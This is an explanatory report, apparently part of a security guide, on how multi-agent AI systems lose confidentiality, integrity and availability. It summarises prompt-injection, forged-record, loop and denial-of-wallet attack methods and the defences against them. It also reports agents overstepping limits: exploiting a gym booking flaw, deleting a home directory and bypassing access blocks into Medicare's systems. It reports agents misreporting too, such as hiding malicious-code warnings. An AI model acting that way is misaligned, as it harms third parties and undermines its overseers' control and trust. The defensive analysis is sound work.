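| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

An appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1-mini on the largest database, but the paper's breakdown by type of attack fits 9. o4-mini leaked only once in 3,000 runs.

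GPT-4.1 leaked only a third to a half as often when the attacker didn't know the database's layout. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection, which is fair for Gemini but not for GPT-4.1. Database size made no consistent difference.

All five questions concerned department names, so they were likely to bring up the planted text. The rates apply to queries of that kind, and a company whose queries seldom retrieved the poisoned record would see fewer leaks. The planted text also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the questions from 92–100% to 62–78%, so staff might notice odd answers before anyone noticed a theft.

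### Why a stronger orchestrator did not help

Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing when it ran all three agents. When it ran only the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other two agents, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries, which is not much better than GPT-4.1-mini alone. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once in 84 queries, and in four of the six settings it didn't leak at all.

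The difference came from the database agent, GPT-4.1-mini, which was the only agent to read the planted text in its original form. It reworded the text in a way that hid its purpose. Sonnet 4 could recognise this kind of attack, but it received only the reworded version, which looked like an ordinary report from another agent.

Sonnet 4's resistance also depended on the task. In another setup, the researchers removed the email agent and changed the planted text to an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. Sonnet 4 then leaked once in 9 to 12 queries if the attacker knew the layout, and once in 78 to 500 if not. According to the logs, it had called the planted text malicious in the email setup but treated nearly identical text in the new setup as an obstacle to its work. Naik and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught it to notice suspicious email addresses.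 A company that tested only the email route would have overestimated the model's resistance.

### Tests on 2026 models

The five models in OMNI-LEAK date from 2025. Two later studies tested related failures on 2026 models, though neither attempted the same theft.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) hid forged records among genuine files and asked two coding products, Claude Code and Codex, questions whose answers were in the files. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot: its date was too early, and it lacked a catalogue entry that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 directed the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often the answer followed the forgery, out of 180 questions.

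| Product and forgery | Orchestrator read the files | Cheaper model read them alone | Orchestrator relied on the cheaper model | Orchestrator relied on an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The results with an equal model show that delegation alone did not cause the errors. The paper's title is slightly too pessimistic, since the combined system did better than the cheaper model alone in all three tests. The pattern holds only for forgeries that the orchestrator can detect. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, so delegating to a weaker worker could add few further errors.

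As in OMNI-LEAK, the warning signs often failed to reach the orchestrator. In the test with five forged documents, Opus 5 detected the missing catalogue entry every time it read the files, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. Opus 5 still gave the false answer after 21 of those 96 reports, compared with 54 of the 84 that omitted the warning. Fuller reports would probably help, but the orchestrator also has to act on them.

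The researchers had required the orchestrators to delegate, and in Claude Code they removed the orchestrator's own file tools. In a smaller test of 40 questions, letting the orchestrator read the record directly cut the errors from 15 to none. Planted instructions, as opposed to forged records, failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. That is encouraging for defending against attacks like OMNI-LEAK, although an attacker could switch to text that looks like a record.

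MasDrift had no attacker. Each of its 600 office tasks allowed some actions and reserved others until the user approved them. For example, an agent was allowed to prepare a batch of supplier payments but not to issue it, although it had the tools for both. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, groups of equal agents in 0.7%, and groups under a supervisor in 11.7%. The rate for supervised groups rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Companies still have a reason to use supervisors, because supervised groups completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the others.

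Supervised groups took reserved actions more often when they mixed models. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the group took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol groups and about 9.4% for all-Nano groups. Every all-Sol rate in the paper is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 tasks rather than the stated 600, but the gap is too wide for a smaller sample to change the conclusion.

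In groups made up entirely of Sol, the stronger model, the user's restriction became weaker or vanished in 44.7% of tasks, usually at the first hand-off, according to a language model that Xu and colleagues used to judge the transcripts. Sol workers tended to hold back anyway, but Nano workers given the same incomplete instructions used whatever tools they had. Here a strong orchestrator left out the limits that weak workers needed, whereas in OMNI-LEAK a weak worker hid the danger from a strong orchestrator. Testing each model by itself would have missed both failures.

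Xu and colleagues also describe an accident from July 2026. A user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised.

### False error messages and recruited agents

In control-flow hijacking, an attacker changes which agents the orchestrator calls and in what order. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates this with false error messages. A user asks to see a file, and the file contains a notice that it will open only if someone runs it as a program. The file-reading agent reports the notice as an ordinary error. The orchestrator tries to solve the problem by having another agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

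The researchers tested three agent frameworks with 2024 models from OpenAI and Google. Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the framework and its orchestrator, while older injection techniques succeeded in at most 1%. The averages are rough, since the paper gives 58% for one arrangement but the four models' rates average 77%. In several runs, the coding agent marked the code as malicious in its notes but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

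The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar weakness in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can recruit one another for tasks they can't finish alone. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's, and planted a request in that user's ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the one Costello had planted the request in. The agents had the administrator's rights because by default they use the rights of whoever starts the task.

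That was a loss of confidentiality. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role, which is a loss of integrity. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. According to Costello, the company confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists the finding as research into a risk rather than as an incident.

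### Identities, checks and expiry dates

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refusing any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. If the retailer's four agents shared one login, the retailer could not tell from the logs which of them had paid a refund, or cut one off without stopping all four. In the procurement scenario, the attacker would have gained much less access if the tool had had its own narrow rights. But separate identities don't stop a confused deputy, because the deputy uses its own genuine key.

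The guidance also recommends that a central service check identity and authorisation at every request. It describes a customer-support agent that keeps relying on the permissions it received at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, uses the support agent to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each call would give the company a chance to refuse the attacker's requests.

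In both OMNI-LEAK and the ServiceNow case, the agents were working for a privileged user, so checking that user's rights again would not have stopped the theft. The system also needs to compare each action with what the user asked for. If the user asked only which department Mark works in, emailing everyone's social security number to a stranger would fail that check.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of restricting agents' tool calls. In both, a separate agent turned the user's request into a rule for each tool, and software checked every call against the rules. In the first, the rules stayed outside the group of agents and nobody could change them. In the second, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them.

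| Result | Rules fixed to the original request | Rules passed from agent to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Fewer in every model configuration, but not zero | None |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Effect on task completion | A loss of 1.6 percentage points overall | A loss of up to 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 6.6% to 19.3% | 16.2% to 42.0% |

Passing the rules along worked badly because agents couldn't foresee what the later work would require and made the rules too strict. The fixed rules look like the better choice for most companies. The test system approved every call that required a person's confirmation, so a real employee might have stopped some of the remaining violations. Xu and colleagues did not test either method against an attacker.

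Delegated rights should also expire. The guidance advises against letting agents delegate without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The retailer's orchestrator could allow the refund agent to pay up to $38 on one order within ten minutes, so an attacker who took over the refund agent an hour later could not use that right. Expiry would not have stopped OMNI-LEAK, which needed only one request. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore ties delegated authority to a stated purpose. Yang and colleagues consider it an open problem to revoke authority that has already spread through credentials and stored state, which is another reason to keep the time limits short.

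### Labels for secrecy and trust

Labels mark the data itself, so the same restrictions apply whichever agent holds it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels to record who may see a piece of data and which sources influenced it. The labels for who may see data correspond to a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed in the 1970s to protect military secrets. The labels for sources correspond to Kenneth Biba's model from the same decade, which reversed Bell and LaPadula's rules to protect trustworthy data from contamination.

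| | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Secrecy | Trustworthiness |
| Reading | Nobody reads data above their clearance | Nobody reads data less trustworthy than their own level |
| Writing | Nobody writes to a less secret place | Nobody writes to a more trustworthy place |
| Example at the retailer | An agent that has read customers' addresses can't post on the public website | The refund agent can't read a stranger's email |

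A company needs to consider both the secrecy and the trustworthiness of information, because they vary independently. For example, a customer's email about a medical device is private, but the retailer has no reason to trust any instruction in it.

When an agent combines several pieces of data, its output takes the strictest labels among them:

secrecy of output = highest secrecy of any input

trust in output = lowest trust in any input

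*SPA* (2026) applies this rule to everything a model writes after reading untrusted data, so an attacker can't raise the status of a claim by having an agent rewrite it. Labels would have blocked the OMNI-LEAK theft in two places. The social security numbers would have been labelled secret, which would have kept them from being sent to an outside address. The department name came from a field that an attacker could edit, so its label would have prevented anything based on it from triggering an email.

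Biba's rules, applied strictly, would also stop every refund at the retailer, since every claim begins with an email from a customer. The retailer would need controlled exceptions. For example, ordinary software could take the order number from the email, look it up in the database and pass only the stored order to the refund agent, so that the agent never sees the customer's words.

Some systems reduce the conflict by using two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL and FIDES follow this pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). FIDES also tracks labels as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert agents from their tasks. FIDES completed a wide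 range of tasks securely, with "a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected agents. AgentDojo tests single agents, so the result doesn't show how much utility a chain of agents would lose.

*Language-Based Agent Control* points out that CaMeL checks where data goes only if the company has written policies for it. Without policies, planted text can't choose which tool to call, but it may still supply the address an email is sent to. *SafeFlow* (2026) extends labels to groups of agents by copying them with every message and retrieval. A label stays until a written release rule removes it, whatever explanation a model gives.

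### When an agent rewords the data

Labels are easy to lose if software assigns them by looking for particular words. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a note about fixing a critical bug in a confidential project. One model replaces the project's name with "flagship project", and another shortens the note to "Improved login security". A filter that searches for the project's name then finds no match, although part of the confidential meaning remains. The paper calls this semantic laundering.

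Data can also influence a decision without leaving any trace in the wording. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation. Suppose the retailer's orchestrator approves a claim because of a planted email, then sends the refund agent only the word "pay". Comparing that message with the email would not reveal the connection, because the two share no wording.

Giving output the strictest labels of its inputs avoids both problems because the rule ignores the wording, but it restricts too much. An orchestrator that has read one private email and one untrusted document must treat everything it writes afterwards as private and untrusted, even a reply that uses neither. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels precisely through a language model as an open problem, and warns that the cautious rule can prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. It suggests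 labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains, but an estimate can be wrong and would weaken the guarantee.

The retailer can limit the damage by giving the orchestrator a fresh context for each claim, so that one customer's email restricts only that customer's claim.

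## Availability, blocked agents and runaway cost

If strict labels stop the retailer's agents from paying any refunds, nobody's data leaks and no false payment goes out, but customers with valid claims get nothing. The retailer has lost availability, because authorised users can't get the service when they need it. Attackers can cause the same loss by keeping agents busy with useless work or by using up the agents' money and computing capacity.

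### What counts as an availability failure

Suppose the retailer's desk normally answers a customer within two minutes, at a cost of three cents. If it starts to misjudge claims but still answers everyone promptly, it has a quality or integrity problem, not an availability failure. If each answer is correct and prompt but costs $3, the retailer loses money, but the desk is still available and customers are unaffected.

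Slowness is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues exclude ordinary delay and count only attacks that degrade service for others. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, uses a broader definition that includes a tool that stalls an agent for a long time, even if it eventually returns a valid result. The legal definition requires "timely" access, so a company can't ignore delay altogether.

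Under the workable test in *OTora* (2026), a delay counts as an availability failure if it breaks a service-level limit, which is a maximum time or cost set by the operator. The paper's attacks made agents take more than ten times as long while their answers stayed correct. At the retailer, a two-minute reply would take 20 minutes or more. A 20-minute reply breaks a five-minute limit but not a one-hour limit. Unless the retailer sets the limit in advance, it can't tell a slow day from an availability failure.

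### When the budget runs out

Most companies pay a vendor for each token their agents read or write. An attacker can exploit this by making the agents do work that the company has to pay for, which is called denial of wallet. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers also pay for what they use.

Suppose the retailer normally spends $80 a day on its desk and has set a limit of $200. An attacker's requests use up the $200 by noon. Customers who write in the morning still get answers, so until noon the retailer loses only money. The software then stops the agents, and customers who write in the afternoon get no service. Without the limit, the desk would stay open and the bill would keep growing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, describe the same two outcomes, interrupted tasks if there is a budget and runaway spending if there isn't.

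In the morning, the retailer could still have prevented the outage by blocking the attacker or raising the limit, so it makes more sense to treat the shrinking budget as a threat to availability and the refusals after noon as the loss. Who loses the service depends on how the retailer applies its limit. If each customer account had its own allowance, the attacker's requests would have stopped and everyone else's would have continued.

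### Multiplying calls and failures

Groups of agents can overload themselves because agents create work for one another. If each task spawns three more, to a depth of five, one request makes

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 calls

Two-thirds of the calls are at the deepest level, so stopping one level earlier cuts the total to 121. Allowing each task to spawn only two more, at the original depth, cuts it to 63. Retries multiply in the same way. If five layers of software each try a failing request three times, the service at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 requests instead of one when it is already failing.

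A chain of agents also has more ways to fail. If five agents must all work, and each does so 99% of the time, independently, the share of requests that succeed is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

The desk would fail about 49 of every 1,000 requests, compared with ten for a single agent. Fewer requests fail on average when the agents share causes of failure, although shared causes do harm when agents vote. If all five agents fail only when their common model vendor does, the desk fails ten of every 1,000 requests, but a single vendor outage stops all its work.

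If a request needed all 364 calls to succeed, and each had a 99% chance of success, fewer than 3% of requests would succeed. A system that divides its work this finely needs to retry failed calls, which adds more calls, or manage without some of the results.

### Agents held in repetition

In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that blocks agents and spreads between them. They call an agent blocked if, from some point on, it keeps producing the same useless response. The attacker plants an instruction that tells an agent to repeat itself and pass the instruction on. Each response goes to the agent's neighbours and also becomes its own next input, which keeps it blocked. If every agent obeyed, the attack would eventually block every agent that messages from the first one could reach.

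The researchers tested groups of three, five and ten agents in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. They ran each configuration ten times, starting from a random agent. The table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten, where every agent could see the others' messages. The comparison attack was a simpler instruction to repeat an action many times and get other agents to do the same.

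| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simpler attack blocked more agents than CORBA at every group size in both frameworks, although the paper presents CORBA as the stronger attack. In AutoGen groups of five, the simpler attack blocked 74% of agents and CORBA blocked 22%.

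CORBA had a clearer advantage when agents could message only certain others, in a chain, ring, tree, star or random network. It blocked 57% to 98% of the agents, depending on the model and arrangement, while the simpler attack blocked 32% to 82%. CORBA took four to eight turns on average to reach its peak, and it was fastest in the star, where one central agent connects to all the others. The retailer's desk is also a star, with the orchestrator at the centre.

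A monitor built on GPT-4o intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks. However, its instructions were to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, not repeated harmless messages. Ordinary software that counts repeated messages might do much better, but the researchers did not test it.

The percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a current deployment. All four models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and the agents talked freely, whereas a company's agents usually have a task to finish. The defences in the study did not include a limit on turns, which would at least have ended each run. CORBA also measured blocked agents rather than lost service. At the retailer, blocking the orchestrator would stop every refund even though the other three agents still worked, while blocking an agent that writes monthly reports would not affect refunds.

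### Repeated handoffs and replanning

Newer models can get stuck in a different way, with agents repeatedly delegating a task to one another. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, call their version the Telephone Loop. The attacker controls only the content of web pages that the agents visit. The attacker first uses a page to get the agents to reveal the roles in their team, then uses those roles in later content to persuade each agent that the task belongs to another. The task keeps circulating, and the user never gets a result.

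The researchers compared a single agent with a group, using the same model, task, tools and browser. The attack had no effect on the single agent. It succeeded against groups in 80% of attempts on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it 92% of the time. This is therefore one of the few availability failures that clearly depend on having several agents. Warnings in the agents' instructions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the other vulnerable models only modestly. Letting models reason for longer did not help.

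Errors can start similar loops, because an agent that receives one may retry or make a new plan. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes false timeouts among its simulated attacks. A false error can work even if no agent believes an attacker's instructions, because retrying after a timeout is usually reasonable.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes attempts to start loops among live agents with access to email, a chat service and their own files. Someone who did not own the agents told two of them to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. Other attempts failed, or the loops stopped on their own. One agent checked its files for about three minutes, decided that nothing was changing and stopped. Given a slightly different monitoring task, the same agent started two background programs with no stopping condition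 and announced that the setup was complete.

The nine-day conversation wasted resources, but there is no sign that it denied anyone the service. A much older method caused a clearer availability failure in the same project. One researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, and the agents' email server stopped working.

### Chains of tool calls

A malicious tool can make an agent use as many tokens in one request as those two agents used in nine days. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the tool responds to each call with a notice that more steps remain. The agent has to call again, writing a long piece of filler each time. After the last step, the tool returns the correct answer, so the user notices only the delay.

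The researchers tested six models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. The attack multiplied the models' output by 66 to 658 times. Most of that range comes from differences in how much the models write without the attack. Each model wrote about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query under attack, compared with averages of 87 to 1,298 without it. The 658-fold increase was for Mistral Large, which averaged only 87 tokens without the attack. A company should therefore judge the cost by the absolute number of tokens, because a large multiple of a very small number may still be cheap.

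The attack also reduced the speed of an unrelated task running on the same hardware, by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. The long conversations had raised use of the graphics processors' working memory from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%. This is close to what Yang and colleagues mean by an availability failure, because one party's attack slows down somebody else. It would matter most to a company that runs models on its own machines.

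Monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, whose steps looked like a tedious but legitimate procedure. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost but usually didn't prevent the attack, which used up whatever the cap allowed. The tests ran in a simulator with one tool per task, so the numbers could differ in a working product.

A tool can cause waste even when its description is accurate. In *OverServe* (2026), an agent had a status tool whose description truthfully explained that updates were progressing in the background. In two runs the agent made 42 calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them were status checks.

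### Paying repeatedly for the same text

Denial of wallet can work even when a tool returns only moderately long results. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the earlier conversation each time, and the vendor charges for all of it again. If the first call contains *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls use

*NP* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 input tokens

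With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens and twenty use 230,000, about three and a half times as many. An attacker who controls what a tool returns can lengthen each result or give the agent a reason to make another call.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured this in 243 runs across six families of models. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio does not measure the increase in cost, because ordinary sessions also send more input than their first call contains. Sixty-nine attack sessions with known prices cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while nine ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average. The average attack was therefore about 59 times as expensive, although the ordinary sessions involved a different task.

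The attacks raised costs mainly by making the agent take more turns, rather than by lengthening the text. When the researchers compared sessions of four turns each, two kinds of attack cost only 19% to 31% more than ordinary sessions. A third, which starts with small results and enlarges them later, cost about the same or less.

The published multiples are easy to misread because they compare different quantities:

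| Study | Multiple | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | Up to 14,293 | A session's total input with its own first call |
| *Persistent Billable State* | About 59 | The average price of attack and ordinary sessions |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 66 to 658 | Output tokens with a malicious tool and an honest one |
| *OverServe* | 8.4 | Numbers of tool calls |
| *Clawdrain* | 6 to 7 | Tokens used with a malicious add-on and without one |

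Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that *Clawdrain* (2026) used a realistic installation of OpenClaw and a real vendor's service. Its figure may be closer to what a company would experience than the much larger figures from test harnesses, but it comes from one kind of attack on one product.

### How thin the evidence is

In their September 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence of availability attacks between agents, and named CORBA as the main case. They found much more evidence of how attacks spread and manipulate group decisions. The Telephone Loop is also direct evidence, but it comes from one test environment.

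Most of the research on cost shows how expensive a single agent can become when it uses a malicious tool. A group of agents could plausibly multiply that cost by passing the long results around, but these studies did not measure this. Zhang, Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker already controls a tool's results, and they don't estimate how often that happens. A company can therefore use this work to decide what to limit, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

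### Limits, and how attackers can use them

Every common control on runaway work stops or restricts something, so an attacker who can trigger the control can use it to stop legitimate work.

| Control | What it does | How someone could use it to deny service |
|---|---|---|
| Call and depth limits | End a task after a set number of calls or levels of delegation | Add useless steps so that a genuine claim reaches the limit before the refund |
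| Budget for each agent | Caps the tokens or money an agent can use | Send long emails until the intake agent has nothing left for other customers |
| Timeout | Abandons a call that takes too long | Slow a tool until it just misses the deadline every time |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after repeated failures, then tries again later | Submit many claims that are bound to fail, so that the breaker cuts off payments for everyone |
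| Isolation | Gives each customer or function its own share of capacity | Open many accounts and claim many shares |
| Partial service | Keeps some functions running when others stop | Keep triggering it so that the full service never returns |

Fixed limits can also do this damage without an attacker. Zhang, Xia and colleagues placed four limits in the software that decides what to send to the model next, capping the size of the input, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls and the total price. Together the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings. But the moderate setting allowed only five consecutive tool turns, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks, which took 8 to 12 steps each. When the researchers applied the turn limit only if the input was also growing abnormally, that limit interrupted none of the 60 tasks, although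 the price limit still stopped seven.

In a separate test of 24 longer tasks, agents completed 13 with a fixed limit of 10 cents and 22 when the software could release up to 16 cents after checking that the work had progressed. The larger budget may explain the whole improvement, since the researchers did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents. The nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had all passed nine of their ten milestones, so the company would have paid for nearly all the work and received no result.

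Chen, Lyu and colleagues tried to enforce a firm budget while still letting an agent recover when part of a task fails. Their software divides a task into parts and gives each part one allowance. Before every call, it reserves the most that the call could cost, so the total can't exceed the budget, as it can when a limit is applied only after a call has finished. If a part runs out or gets stuck, the agent can draw on a shared recovery fund, which never refills. If it did, an attacker could cause repeated failures and collect a new allowance each time.

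The defence worked well against oversized tool results, reducing token use by 76.9% at the highest attack intensity with a Qwen model. It worked less well when an attacker repeatedly inserted useless text that stayed in the conversation. At the highest intensity of that attack, the defence cut token use by 22.5%, but agents completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% without the defence and 76% without an attack. The defence therefore lowered the cost of running the system under this attack but made the service less available.

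The retailer can reduce that problem by choosing carefully whose allowance runs out. An allowance for each customer works against a customer who sends abusive requests, but not against a malicious delivery-tracking tool, because every honest customer whose order needs tracking would use up their own allowance. The retailer also needs a separate limit on the tool and a way to handle claims without the tool.

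The retailer also can't expect tools to include these protections. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the full code of 95 projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and just one limited cost. When the researchers reported the risk, the maintainers of the standard's Python software replied that the application running the agent is responsible for handling it. This is reasonable, since a tool doesn't have access to the total cost, but it leaves the retailer to set the limits itself.

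A checking service that all the agents share is a single point of failure. People can also stop a service by mistake. The looping experiment in *Agents of Chaos* followed an incident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. But a user had been prompting them every few messages. A log of who started each exchange would have shown this before anyone turned off a working agent.

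Planned partial service reduces the harm from all of these failures. If the refund agent stops, the intake agent can still record claims and employees can pay the urgent ones. If the desk receives 1,000 claims a day and employees can handle 200, the backlog grows by 800 claims each day that an attacker keeps the refund agent offline. The retailer therefore also needs to decide who can restore full service and what checks must come first.

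## Whether three properties are enough

If an attacker keeps the retailer's refund agent offline for a week, employees will face thousands of unpaid claims and may approve some false ones in their hurry. The outage is a loss of availability, and the false payments are a loss of integrity. Most of the failures described so far fit the three properties this easily, which makes it tempting to claim that every security failure of a multi-agent deployment is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The claim has three premises:

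1. Every security failure harms some information or service, including the decisions and actions of agents.
2. There are only three ways to do that harm. Information reaches the wrong party, something changes when it shouldn't, or a service is missing when someone needs it.
3. The company has decided what each participant may read, change and use, so there is a definite answer to what "wrong" and "shouldn't" mean.

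A denial-of-wallet attack is an awkward case for the three properties. If the retailer has no spending limit, the attack can cost it a great deal of money without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The simplest fix is to list the budget as an asset.

The claim is also only about naming losses. A security team needs to identify possible losses before they happen, and labels that cover every loss could still be a poor way to do that.

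### The cascade scenario

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026 includes a scenario in which all three properties fail in turn. Planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks to one another and choose their own tools, with little checking. The failures start with a small flaw in how the system coordinates the agents.

| Step | Property that fails | What a team studying only that property could find |
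|---|---|---|
| The agents keep replanning and handing off unclear subtasks, until tool calls and messages strain the system | Availability | The loop, and the need for a limit on calls |
| Parts of the system fail, agents invent outputs, and later agents accept them as true | Integrity | Unchecked outputs |
| An agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends back harmful instructions and compromises another agent | Integrity | Planted instructions in tool results |
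| False information spreads between agents that trust each other, and the attack reaches sensitive stored documents | Confidentiality | Agents with more access to documents than they need |

Each loss in the scenario fits a property, so the scenario doesn't contradict the claim about naming. Three separate analyses could also have found every weakness in the table, but they would probably have missed the connections between them. A team studying availability might rate the loop as a brief slowdown, and a team studying confidentiality might check the tools that the agents normally use and find them safe. Neither team would have reason to check which tools the agents choose when the system is overloaded.

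The scenario is hypothetical, and the guidance doesn't explain why strain would lead an agent to a worse tool. Yang and colleagues describe a similar chain in their survey, in which harmful influence spreads, redirects later behaviour, enters a group decision, acquires delegated authority and exposes data. Meanwhile, overloaded resources weaken the monitoring that might have stopped it. They assembled the chain from several papers and say that no single study demonstrates all of it.

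A team can look for such connections by taking each property in turn, supposing that it has failed, and asking what the agents and employees would do next. Three properties give six ordered pairs:

| Failure | Further loss | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Integrity | The payment service times out, and the orchestrator records a refund as paid |
| Availability | Confidentiality | The filter between agents crashes, and messages go through unfiltered |
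| Integrity | Availability | A false note in the shared memory tells the agents that refunds are suspended |
| Integrity | Confidentiality | A wrong order number makes the records agent return another customer's address |
| Confidentiality | Integrity | A fraudster finds a password in an agent's instructions and edits orders |
| Confidentiality | Availability | The retailer takes the desk offline to investigate a leak |

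Longer chains are pairs joined end to end. The guidance's cascade joins the first pair in the table to the fourth.

Protecting one property can also damage another. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. A team that measured only availability would record an improvement.

Tests can find connections that nobody thought of. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point to a proposal to use chaos engineering on groups of agents. Testers deliberately delay or corrupt messages, or make some agents fail, and watch how the rest respond. The retailer could slow its payment service in a test copy of the desk and check whether the orchestrator waits, reports the problem or invents a result.

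### Harm with no attacker

An Australian man's AI assistant caused minor harm without an attacker. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. It found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant found that the system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list.

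He asked the assistant to undo the removal, and it replied that it couldn't, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026, but ABC News didn't report it until August.

The gym's waiting list changed improperly, so this was a loss of integrity. Whether the change was unauthorised depends on whose authorisation counts:

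- The man had asked to move up the list but hadn't explicitly approved removing anyone.
- The gym had presumably never meant to let customers remove each other.
- The gym's software accepted the request, because it lacked adequate authorisation checks.

The gym should decide who may change its waiting list, and a missing check in the software is not a decision by the gym. If permission meant whatever the software accepts, nothing would have gone wrong. The premise that someone has settled what is authorised therefore holds only if the analysis specifies whose decision counts for each asset. The same gap appears in the confused deputy problem, where software permits an action that its owner never meant to allow.

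The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. Such a review could have helped here if the assistant had described the step as removing a stranger, not just as moving its user up.

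The breach of Medicare's Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026 was more serious. The service is an Australian government portal that publishes figures on the country's universal healthcare system. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the service, according to the AI Incident Database. Australian officials said the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

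OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologised. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

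This case fits the properties better than the gym incident does. Opening non-public files is a loss of confidentiality even if the files contain no personal data, and writing to someone else's server is a loss of integrity. There was also little doubt that the access was unauthorised, because the portal had repeatedly refused it.

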